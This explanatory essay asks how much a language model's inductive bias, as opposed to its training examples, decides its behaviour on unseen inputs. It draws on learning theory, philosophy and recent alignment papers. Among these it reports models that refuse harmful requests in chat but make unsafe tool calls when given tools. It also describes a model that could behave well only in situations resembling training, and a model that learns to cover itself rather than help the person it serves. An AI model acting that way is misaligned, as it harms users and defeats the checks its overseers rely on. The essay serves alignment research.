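# Whether training examples are themselves interpreted through a model's inductive bias

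## What a training example fixes and what the learner adds

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn from text. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Developers want the finished model to behave in certain ways, such as helping with a tax question, refusing to help poison someone, and reporting truthfully what it has done. Getting a model to behave as they want is called alignment, and much of it consists of training on examples.

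A person can read a training example, but its effect is harder to determine because the trained model will also respond to inputs that match no example exactly. Those responses depend on the learner's inductive bias as well as on the examples. The dispute is over how much this matters, and whether a developer who trains on every kind of case she can foresee has better reason to trust the model's responses than one who trains on fewer cases and relies on the model to generalize from them.

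### How a language model is built

Training runs in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as training the model to predict what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a news article, code or a forum thread. The result is a base model, which is fluent and knowledgeable but not yet an assistant.

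Midtraining continues this training on selected documents. The term has no standard meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as a phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes more specialized material with general text. This phase is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than the final stages. Developers can also use midtraining for alignment. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the documents used for this purpose as containing facts, rules or motivations that should influence the model's later behavior, and as reading like ordinary documents rather than conversations between a user and an assistant.

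The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, each of which pairs an input with the answer the developers want. The model learns to predict that answer just as it learned to predict web pages. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

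*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data was used to train a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Midtraining used 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model. Training on demonstrations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning came after these stages. The examples people usually mean by "alignment data" therefore reach a network that trillions of tokens have already shaped.

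### What one example does

A fine-tuning example has an input *x* and a desired output *y*. The training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to make *y* more likely after *x*, then moves the weights very slightly in that direction. In practice, it averages over a batch of examples. A long answer provides many training targets, one per token, because the model predicts each token from the input and the preceding part of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output instead of being given *y*, and the reward determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that output.

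Either way, all that remains of the example afterwards is a change to the weights, and the network uses the same weights for every other input. Training on *x* therefore moves the predictions at some different input *x′* as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula for the size of that movement, which comes from work by Ren and Sutherland. For one small step, and leaving out a minor error term, it reads

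$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

The left side is the change in the log probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token at *x′*. On the right, η is the step size, *G* measures the gap between the model's current prediction at *x* and the desired output, and *A* depends only on the model's current prediction at *x′*. *K* matters most here. It measures how much a weight change that shifts the outputs at *x* also shifts them at *x′*. When *K* is near zero, training on *x* has almost no effect on the prediction at *x′*, and the effect grows as *K* gets larger.

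The person who wrote the example chose *x* and *y*, but *K* comes from the network and its current weights. The model's "interpretation" of the example is how training on it changes the model's behavior on other inputs, meaning which inputs are affected and in what direction. Two networks trained on the same pair can change in different ways.

Marks and Lindsey's group describe the same thing at a higher level. In their account, pretraining enables a model to imitate many characters, or personas, each with a consistent pattern of behavior, such as being careful, sycophantic or malicious. To predict the effect of training on *x* and *y*, they ask what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*, and they expect the model to become more like that character. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it yields predictions that a list of examples alone does not.

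### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a learner sees a dozen pictures, with every red circle labeled "dax" and every blue square labeled "fep". The learner then sees a red square.

The rules "red things are dax" and "round things are dax" both fit all twelve pictures but give opposite answers for the thirteenth. Rival rules are rules that agree on all the training examples and disagree elsewhere. A thousand more red circles and blue squares would not help to choose between these two. The learner still gives an answer for the thirteenth picture, because a classifier only produces labels.

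The picture adapts one from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021), which used green and purple shapes in a design taken from experimental psychology. People have a well-documented tendency to name things by shape, so most would probably call the red square a fep. A learner that relied on color would call it a dax, and its rule would fit the training pictures just as well. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit its examples equally well.

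A learner needs some bias to learn anything, so "bias" here does not mean a defect. The essay *Inductive Bias* gives the example of an observer drawing balls from an urn. If she starts by treating every possible sequence of balls as equally likely, the balls she has drawn tell her nothing about the next one, even after a million draws. The bias also has to suit the world. AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases?* gives an example of one that does not, in which someone logs her energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to forecast the future. The forecast is decent between the points, but beyond them it falls forever, while real energy goes up and down. No amount of extra data of the same kind would fix this.

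A *discriminating example*, one on which rival rules give different answers, can break a tie between them. A blue circle labeled "fep" would refute the rule that round things are dax, and most people who saw it would switch to color and call the red square a dax. But it is also consistent with the rule that red circles are dax and everything else is fep, which makes the red square a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the blue circle also has no effect on how a learner classifies the red square if the learner counts the features a new item shares with old ones, because the two have neither color nor shape in common. So the value of even a well-chosen example depends partly on the learner.

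A language model's inductive bias changes during training. Its architecture and training algorithm contribute some of it, and each completed stage adds more. Here, *prior* means the inductive bias a model brings to a given stage, including what earlier training left in it. This is slightly broader than the term "pretraining prior" in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI developer Anthropic, where it means the expectations a model has absorbed from its pretraining text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the model falls back on these expectations where safety training has provided too little coverage. Under the broader definition, the data from one stage, such as midtraining documents, becomes part of the prior for the next.

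### Two strategies and the case for the first

*Coverage-based alignment* means training a model to behave well using examples of each kind of case the developers expect. *Generalization-based alignment* means training it on a limited set of examples and relying on it to extend them to new cases. Nobody pursues the first in pure form. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they cannot list every scenario in which a model might misbehave and train on each, and Baines and colleagues start from the same premise. In practice, developers choose whether to put their next round of effort into a few thousand more demonstrations for some neglected situation or into changing how the model extends the demonstrations it already has.

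*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing, plausible hypotheses about training a model on a written specification of good behavior. A model trained on the reasons behind the rules might work out the right action in situations that no rule addresses. Alternatively, more rules, stated more explicitly, might work better because they leave less open to interpretation, while values may be too vague to constrain the model's behavior.

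Many people find coverage the safer of the two because they can read what it consists of. The nearest published statement of this view concerns rules, not training data. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith say that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and that violations are easier to spot. Good judgment gives up some of these advantages but adapts to situations that rules fail to anticipate. They mostly favor judgment, and keep firm rules for cases where errors would be severe. An earlier Anthropic post, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, recommends explicit written values over values that a model picks up implicitly from human feedback, because written values are easier to understand and adjust.

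A large file of demonstrations is less like a rulebook than it looks, because a demonstration shows the decision in one case without stating, as a written rule does, which other cases it covers. Once a developer trains a model to follow a rule, the rule also has its effect through examples. Askell and Carlsmith suggest, as a risk rather than a finding, that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, might generalize to being the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Every transcript would still follow the rule, so checking the transcripts against it would not reveal the problem.

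### The challenge in three steps

The argument against a sharp division between the two strategies is short.

1. The training examples are finite, and the model will meet inputs that are not among them.
2. Many different rules fit those examples, and the rules disagree about some of the other inputs.
3. The learner's inductive bias picks among the rules that fit.

If all three hold, a developer who relies on coverage also relies on the prior for everything her examples leave open, including what counts as another case of the same kind. She groups cases as "requests for medical advice", but whether a demonstration about aspirin affects how the model handles a question about insulin depends on how the network connects the two, which *K* measured above.

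The first step is beyond dispute, and the third is close to being a definition. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude, without qualification, that extrapolation is always underdetermined by data. The second step is logically true, but how much it matters in practice is debatable. With two colors and two shapes, four labeled pictures cover every case. One could argue that enough varied examples come close to this for realistic inputs, and that the remaining rival rules differ from the intended one only on inputs nobody will ever send. That argument may well hold for a narrow tool, such as a model that sorts invoices, but it is weaker for a general assistant that acts on its own in settings its developers have not seen.

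It also addresses only one of the two ways that Baines and colleagues say training can fall short. The examples may cover too few kinds of situation, or the situations may be familiar but the examples don't settle *why* the demonstrated behavior was right, so a model can match every demonstration while acting on the wrong motivation. The learner of dax and fep would face the first problem with a green triangle. The second is already present when the learner correctly labels a red circle, because that answer is no evidence about which rule produced it.

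### Four senses of "inspectable"

Another claim is that examples can be inspected, while a prior is hidden in the weights. "Inspectable" can mean four things, and a fair comparison judges both the data and the prior on each.

Something is *readable* if people can look at it and understand it. Demonstrations are readable in this sense, unlike a table of weights. Much of a model's prior also began as text, but that text is hard to inspect because there is so much of it. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than thirty thousand years to get through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens.

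A prior is *predictive* if people can tell from it how the model will behave. Being able to read the prior does not guarantee this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples that were each appropriate in their own context. They found misbehavior in other contexts and concluded that the training data alone is a poor guide to the result. A prior might also be predictive but unreadable, if tests on one set of cases reliably forecast behavior on another.

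An influence on what a model learns is *editable* if people can change it and measure the effect. Deleting a bad demonstration takes seconds, but measuring the effect takes another training run and more tests. Developers can also edit a prior, less directly, by midtraining on different documents, and measuring that effect takes the same work.

Finally, it is *checkable by outsiders* if people other than the developer can do any of this. Explicit data has an advantage here only if someone publishes it. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, and they note that the leading open research on reinforcement learning builds on models whose pretraining and midtraining data remain undisclosed. An auditor without the data cannot read the demonstrations, but if she has access to the finished model, she can still show it a red square and record the answer.

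## Working out what the examples leave open

In a small enough case, one can list every rule that fits a set of examples and see exactly what the examples leave open. Suppose a developer trains an office assistant to ask permission before certain actions. She describes each action by three yes/no features: whether it spends money, whether it deletes something, and whether it contacts anyone outside the company. That gives 2³ = 8 kinds of action. A rule assigns "ask" or "go ahead" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. She labels five of the eight kinds.

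| Spends money | Deletes something | Contacts outsiders | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | go ahead |
| no | yes | no | go ahead |
| yes | no | no | ask |
| yes | yes | no | ask |
| yes | no | yes | ask |
| no | no | yes | (none) |
| no | yes | yes | (none) |
| yes | yes | yes | (none) |

Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels cut 256 rules to 8. Those eight all match her labels, and together they cover every possible combination of answers for the three unlabeled kinds. For each of those kinds, four rules give "ask" and four give "go ahead".

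Two of the eight are rules that somebody might want. The money rule is to ask before spending money, and the wider rule is to ask before spending money or contacting outsiders. Only the wider rule requires asking before sending a free email to a journalist. Another of the eight is bizarre. It requires asking before spending money unless the action also deletes something and contacts outsiders, yet it fits the five labels exactly as well as the sensible rules do.

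Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use almost the same example, with bowls of oatmeal that are each described by temperature, color and smell and labeled tasty or not. They label six of the eight kinds of bowl, which leaves four rules that fit the labels and the same even split.

### Why a learner without a bias has no answer

A cautious learner could keep all eight rules and answer only where they agree. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who studied such learners, called the set of rules still consistent with the examples the *version space*. The learner removes from this set any rule that a new example contradicts. If it starts from all 256 rules, the remaining rules split evenly on every unlabeled kind, no matter how many labels it has, so it answers only for the kinds the developer labeled. In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for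 Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell concluded that an unbiased learner cannot classify anything new.

Suppose the learner now has a bias and considers only rules that, for each feature, require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. There are 27 such rules, or 28 with "never ask", and only the money rule fits the five labels. The learner now has an answer for all three open kinds, and the assistant emails the journalist without asking. The labels haven't changed, so all of the new confidence comes from the restriction. If the developer wanted the wider rule, this learner could never have found it, because "money *or* outsiders" is not a rule of the permitted form.

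Outright restrictions are brittle. If the developer labels the same kind of action "ask" on Monday and "go ahead" on Tuesday, no rule fits and the version space is empty. Neural networks mostly work differently. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes them as having soft inductive biases, which leave every rule possible but favor some over others that fit equally well. His running example is curve fitting. Many high-order polynomials pass through a handful of points on a straight line. A fitting procedure that penalizes higher-order terms more heavily picks the line, but it can still bend the curve if later points don't fall on that line.

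### From counting to odds

Probability gives a way to track soft preferences. Write *D* for the labels in the training examples, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ for two rules. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r_1)}{P(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds between the rules, before the learner sees any labels. The middle fraction compares how probable each rule made the labels. When two rules fit the examples equally well, the middle fraction is 1, so the odds don't change.

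Suppose the learner starts out favoring the money rule over the wider rule by 9 to 1. The odds are still 9 to 1 after the five labels, and after five thousand more examples of the same five kinds. The examples do eliminate other rules, whose share of the probability shifts to these two. The learner therefore becomes surer that one of the two is right, but learns nothing about which one.

An email to a journalist with the label "ask" is different. If the learner assumes that 5 percent of labels are mistakes, this one example multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, and they move from 9 to 1 for the money rule to about 2 to 1 against it. (How many such examples it takes to overrule a prior depends on how lopsided the prior was.)

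The calculation takes the developer's choice of inputs as given. A learner that also considered why she picked those five might reason that someone who cared about outsiders would have included an email, and so favor the money rule more strongly. People often make inferences like this, but they require an assumption about how the developer chooses examples, which the five labels don't provide.

All of this describes an ideal learner. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't list rules or compute their odds. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured how much the two differ. They trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each copy once it labeled every training example correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers on held-out inputs appeared.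 For comparison, they estimated how often the same patterns would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data, which is the ideal Bayesian answer.

The two sets of frequencies matched closely across several kinds of network, on data that included film reviews and pictures of clothing. Among patterns that all fit the training data perfectly, the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the tie-breaking preference was very strong. The two sets still differed by smaller amounts, which depended on choices such as the optimizer and batch size. These networks gave yes/no answers and started from random weights, so the match is only suggestive for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model.

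Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. Mingard and colleagues trace most of it to the network itself, before any training. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, adopts the working hypothesis that the training algorithm breaks the tie between models that fit the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats the Bayesian's "prior over functions" and the optimization researcher's "implicit regularization" as two ways of describing inductive bias. Whether the network or the training algorithm is responsible, something other than the developer's examples breaks the tie.

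### Changing the learner

Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, without further assumptions, a cleverer learner is no better at working out what the examples leave open. He measured off-training-set error, which counts only errors on inputs that are not in the training examples.

In the permission case, any learner, however sophisticated, must choose answers for the three unlabeled kinds. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. One makes all three of the learner's answers right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Averaged over the eight, the learner scores exactly half, the same as flipping a coin. Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning from labeled examples gives the general result. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many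 possible target rules.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. By the theorem, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse. The theorem therefore goes further than Mitchell's argument, which concerned a learner with no bias. It also applies to learners that have a bias, and it implies that the data alone can't choose that bias, because choosing by held-out performance is itself a way of learning from data and needs its own assumption. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert argued in physical terms that anyone who fits a model to data and expects it to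 work elsewhere is assuming something about the universe.

### Grue, and rivals that no training example can exclude

Mitchell and Wolpert both take the features as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already challenged that assumption in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. *Goodman’s original definition of grue* reproduces the book's wording. No emerald has to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" alike, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for the first emerald examined after *t*.

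Goodman answered the objection that grue is a contrived, complicated word by arguing that this depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise, a speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, bleen otherwise", and would find green the contrived word. So nobody can apply "choose the simplest rule" without first fixing a language in which to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a related point from Goodman, that even if we had a guarantee that past patterns continue, we wouldn't know how to use it, because there are always several patterns to continue.

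In the journalist email example, the developer could settle the choice between the money rule and the wider rule by labeling one more kind of action. Grue doesn't allow this, because before *t* nobody can find an emerald that separates green from grue. The counterpart in training is a rule such as "ask permission in situations like the ones in training, and go ahead everywhere else". Any example the developer adds to refute this rule becomes part of training, and so fits it. But a model can follow the rule only if something in the input reveals whether the situation is like those in training, so her one remaining option is to make training inputs resemble real use so closely that the model can't tell them apart.

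Goodman's own solution was that people are right to generalize with words that have a long record of successful use in predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" has such a record and "grue" has none. A language model pretrained on human writing presumably picks up much of this record, so there is some reason to expect it to prefer "green" to "grue". That preference would come from the model's prior and not from the emeralds in the examples.

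### What the developer meant

Goodman asked which rule the evidence supports, while Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked what makes it true that a person meant one rule rather than another. In Verheggen's summary in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 computes 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past usage.

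She will reply that she meant to go on in the same way. Kripke's response, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, is that "I gave myself only a finite number of examples", and all of them fit both functions. Recalling some further rule she had in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't help either, since the skeptic can reinterpret "count" as well. Kripke took the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule. His faithfulness to Wittgenstein is disputed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke himself presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

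The practical lesson is that a teacher's own rule can be indeterminate, and accepting this doesn't require thinking that 68 + 57 might be 5, which few people do. Suppose the developer never thought about free emails to journalists when she wrote her examples. Then there may be no fact about which rule she was teaching, and an assistant that sends such an email hasn't misread her. She would have to decide the case, because studying her examples or the model wouldn't reveal an answer. Writing the rule down helps, but the phrase "contacting outsiders" also leaves cases open, such as a reply to a contractor who works in the building.

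### Language models that tie on the test as well

So far the examples have been few and the inputs easy to list. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that ties remain even with the large amount of text used to train a language model, and that unlimited data of the same kind would not remove them. They call this non-identifiability, meaning that different models can be indistinguishable by the probabilities they assign to the data.

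Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aabb*. A string qualifies if the counts match and no *a* comes after a *b*. The researchers then gave the model openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it still made the counts match. Such openings have probability zero in the training distribution, so a model can score perfectly on training data and fresh test data whatever it does with them.

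Averaged over 20 training runs, the model matched the counts 43.7 percent of the time, compared with zero for an untrained network. The team also trained one version with extra data chosen to encourage matching counts and another with extra data chosen to discourage it. All three reached the same minimal test loss, the standard measure of prediction error on fresh data, but differed widely in how often they matched the counts.

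Comparing the two extra versions shows that test loss does not detect the difference between them. It is not evidence that inductive bias alone produces large differences, because the two versions saw different data. The evidence for bias is the 43.7 percent, because nothing in the ordinary model's training rewarded it. The setting is also tiny, and impossible openings are a special case, since real prompts are usually rare rather than impossible. Reizinger and colleagues address rare prompts in a second result, about models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that another model can match the training distribution as closely as one likes and still lack this ability, because the relevant prompts are so rare that changing the answers to them barely affects the average.

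Their third case is the most awkward for anyone trying to infer a model's prior from its behavior. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so that they give identical answers to every input, yet diverge after further training on the same data. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers embedded a small transformer inside a larger one without changing its behavior. After pretraining to the same loss, models of the two kinds differed by 10 percent in accuracy on a later task. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the related fact that networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in different ways. They conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. The string experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion,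 since developers can choose tests that separate the rivals they know about. The conclusion does hold for tests that only sample more of the same inputs.

### Memorized examples

One reply is that a network can memorize its examples. Mingard and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which networks perfectly learned random labels for a large set of photographs. No sensible rule connects random labels to pictures, so the networks must have memorized them. A developer can therefore secure the output for an input that appears word for word in training, regardless of the prior.

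This is correct, and for some products it is decisive. A model that handles forty fixed menu options needs only forty correct answers, not a theory of induction. The advantage extends to mixed cases. If nine-tenths of real inputs exactly repeat training inputs, the prior determines the answers to only the remaining tenth. Some critics of Wolpert's theorem call off-training-set error an artificial measure because training and test inputs overlap in practice.

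Conversations with a general assistant rarely repeat exactly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just twenty tokens, and although nearly all are gibberish, the meaningful ones still vastly outnumber any training set. A pure memorizer must still respond to a prompt it has not stored, whether with a fixed default or the answer to the nearest stored prompt, and that choice is an inductive bias. The random-label demonstration shows that a network can memorize nonsense, yet the same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are real, so something besides its capacity and training score must account for the difference.

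### A regular world

The objection specialists press hardest is that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible way the world could be, and nearly all of those are noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving all the remaining rules equal weight assumes a universe where learning is impossible, like the urn whose past draws are no guide to the next ball. The theorem's result that all learners perform equally well follows from that assumption.

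Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that the actual world is different. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Real datasets compress well, unlike random data, and neural networks also favor compressible data. In one experiment, they rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalized on them. In another, untrained language models with random weights favored number sequences with simple descriptions.

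A mathematical guarantee goes with this. In Wilson's version, a learner picks a rule *h* that had prior probability *P(h)*, and *n* is the number of independently drawn training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where *R* is the error rate on new inputs from the same source and *R̂* is the error rate on the training examples. Take 10,000 examples, a perfect training score and δ = 0.05. A rule that one can write in 100 bits, with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, has an error rate of at most about 6 percent. A rule that needs 10,000 bits gets a bound of 59 percent, which is worthless. The prior is inside the guarantee, and the guarantee is only as good as the match between the prior and the rules that turn out to fit.

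So the regularity of the world is a reason to think that a suitable prior exists, and that networks often have one, but what a learner infers from examples still depends on its prior. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he never advocated the equal weighting, and that the unevenness of the real world does not by itself favor any particular algorithm. An algorithm's success depends on how well it fits the particular unevenness. He and his critics still disagree about who has to justify what. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert stresses that the theorems do not rest on equal weighting alone, because there are also as many *priors* that favor one algorithm as favor the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the unjustified equal weighting up a level, to the priors. They keep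 a weaker result, which needs no weighting and is enough for the argument about training examples: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another learner does well.

The regular-world reply has two limits that matter for alignment. First, the bound covers only the average over inputs from the same source as the training examples. An assistant with a 6 percent bound could mishandle every email to a journalist if such emails make up less than 6 percent of its work. Second, the regularities that make airline delays predictable are facts about the world, whereas the rule a developer wants is partly her choice and need not be the simplest one that fits the examples. In the permission example it may well not be, since "ask before spending money" is shorter than the wider rule, and a learner that favors short rules would send the email without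 asking. Human norms also have regularities, and pretraining text is full of them, so a language model's prior may be much better suited to such cases than a preference for short rules alone, though this has to be tested.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Every human teacher also works from a finite number of examples. Children learn to add from a few hundred sums and then agree on the answer to 68 + 57. New employees learn what needs a manager's approval from a handful of incidents. If training data were untrustworthy because the examples fit more than one rule, all education would be untrustworthy too, so that argument must be flawed.

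The objection is right that the count alone doesn't show that training will fail, since the count is equally compatible with a learner that always picks the intended rule and one that never does. But the success of human teaching doesn't refute the three premises either, because factors outside the lesson explain it. Pupils and teachers share a great deal of inductive bias, so a parent who points at a dog and says "dog" doesn't need to rule out "dog until Thursday". Pupils can also ask questions, and teachers have thousands of years of evidence about what children make of examples.

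Only part of that explanation applies to a language model. The model was trained on a huge amount of text by people who extend rules as people do. But it did not grow up as a person, it does not usually ask about its training examples, and the record of how such models extend examples covers only a few years and changes with each new model. The argument therefore gives a reason to gather evidence about how the model extends examples, which a schoolteacher can mostly take for granted with a pupil.

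### Data against bias

Some people in debates about AI safety draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think the past decade of deep learning showed that inductive biases matter much less than researchers used to think, and that data matter much more. There is good evidence for a version of this view. Goldblum and colleagues describe how general-purpose networks replaced methods that engineers had built for one task at a time. Convolutional networks have a built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which are built without this tendency, can show it more strongly than convolutional networks after training.

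Others answer that data and bias don't compete as explanations, because induction needs both. That is logically correct, but it slightly misses the first group's observation that hand-built architectural biases matter much less when training data are abundant and varied. The two positions are compatible because the prior changes from stage to stage. Pretraining can override much of what the architecture contributed, and its effects then become part of the prior at fine-tuning. Someone who believes that data dominate should therefore expect the pretraining data to strongly influence how the model generalizes from the demonstrations.

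### Dependence comes in degrees

A developer depends on a prior wherever her examples leave the answer open, but that prior need not be arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take an explicit set of assumptions as input along with the data, and that one can justify the algorithm relative to those assumptions and then argue about whether they suit the problem. For the office assistant, a bias toward asking permission in unfamiliar cases is better than a bias toward going ahead, and the developer can defend that preference by pointing to the consequences of each kind of mistake.

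Labeling more kinds of action leaves fewer for the prior to decide, but it doesn't reduce the prior's influence on those that remain. Suppose one developer labels seven of the eight kinds of action and another labels two. The first is left with 2 rules that fit and the second with 64. In both cases, the remaining rules split evenly on each unlabeled kind, so the prior matters as much there as it did before any labeling. It affects one kind of action for the first developer and six for the second.

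Outside a toy example, nobody can count the cases that the training examples leave open, partly because that requires knowing which inputs are the same case. It also matters which cases are open and whether anyone has tested them. If a developer leaves only one kind of action open, but that action spends money, deletes files and contacts outsiders all at once, and nobody has checked what the model does there, the developer may be worse off than a colleague who left six harmless kinds open and tested how the model handles them.

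## Checking whether a case is really covered

A developer who says her training data covers a case may mean that the model trained on that exact input, on an input of the same kind, or on the same real situation. Suppose her demonstrations show an office assistant asking permission before emailing a journalist. A request that repeats one of them word for word has *exact coverage*. A request to email a different journalist has *coverage by kind*, provided that emails to outsiders form a kind. *Coverage by situation* depends on what is actually happening. If the assistant reaches the same journalist by posting in a shared chat channel, the event is the same even though the input looks quite different. Identical requests can also come from different situations, such as a test and a real office where the email is sent.

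Only exact coverage can be checked without judging similarity, because a computer can compare the strings. The strings must include everything the model receives, such as standing instructions, earlier messages and any files it has opened.

Short chats repeat surprisingly often. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a public log of 3.2 million conversations with OpenAI's models, about a tenth of which were exact duplicates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, 7.3 percent of the single-message prompts from December 2024 appeared again verbatim in January 2025. Exact coverage therefore helps somewhat for a chatbot, though it leaves out most conversations. It helps much less for an agent that works through someone's mailbox, because the contents differ every time.

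### The learner's sense of similarity

The other two meanings require someone to decide which inputs are alike. The developer's grouping counts only where the network also connects the cases, and *K* measures that connection.

The two ways of sorting can differ a lot. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed. When they tried to predict these changes in advance, similarity between two values' written descriptions, as scored by a standard text-comparison model, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect, while similarity between the network's internal activity when applying the two values had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that two values with similar descriptions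 may be nearly unrelated in training, though an automatic text score is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a correlation of 0.45 still leaves a lot unexplained.

A model can refuse a harmful request in chat and still act on it when it has tools, though most people would see the two as the same kind of case. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with five openly available models. They gave the models matched requests with and without tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade, and a program checked the tool calls against twenty forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The lowest rate makes that model look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls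 was unsafe.

The prompts in that experiment also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording changed along with the setting. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more violations with tools even on identical prompts that models had refused in text, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a gap between text and tool calls in every model it tested. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that refusal training on text alone did carry over to tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe, with one training run each, although the same recipe did not transfer cleanly to every model. A developer whose data contains only chat refusals therefore can't tell from it whether tool calls are covered.

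A model can also group cases by a feature that nobody considered. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give this as an example of a model picking up incidental patterns from batches of training data, such as a style of question that usually came with a false claim. They couldn't inspect Anthropic's data to confirm the cause, but they traced similar failures in a model with public training data to specific patterns in that data.

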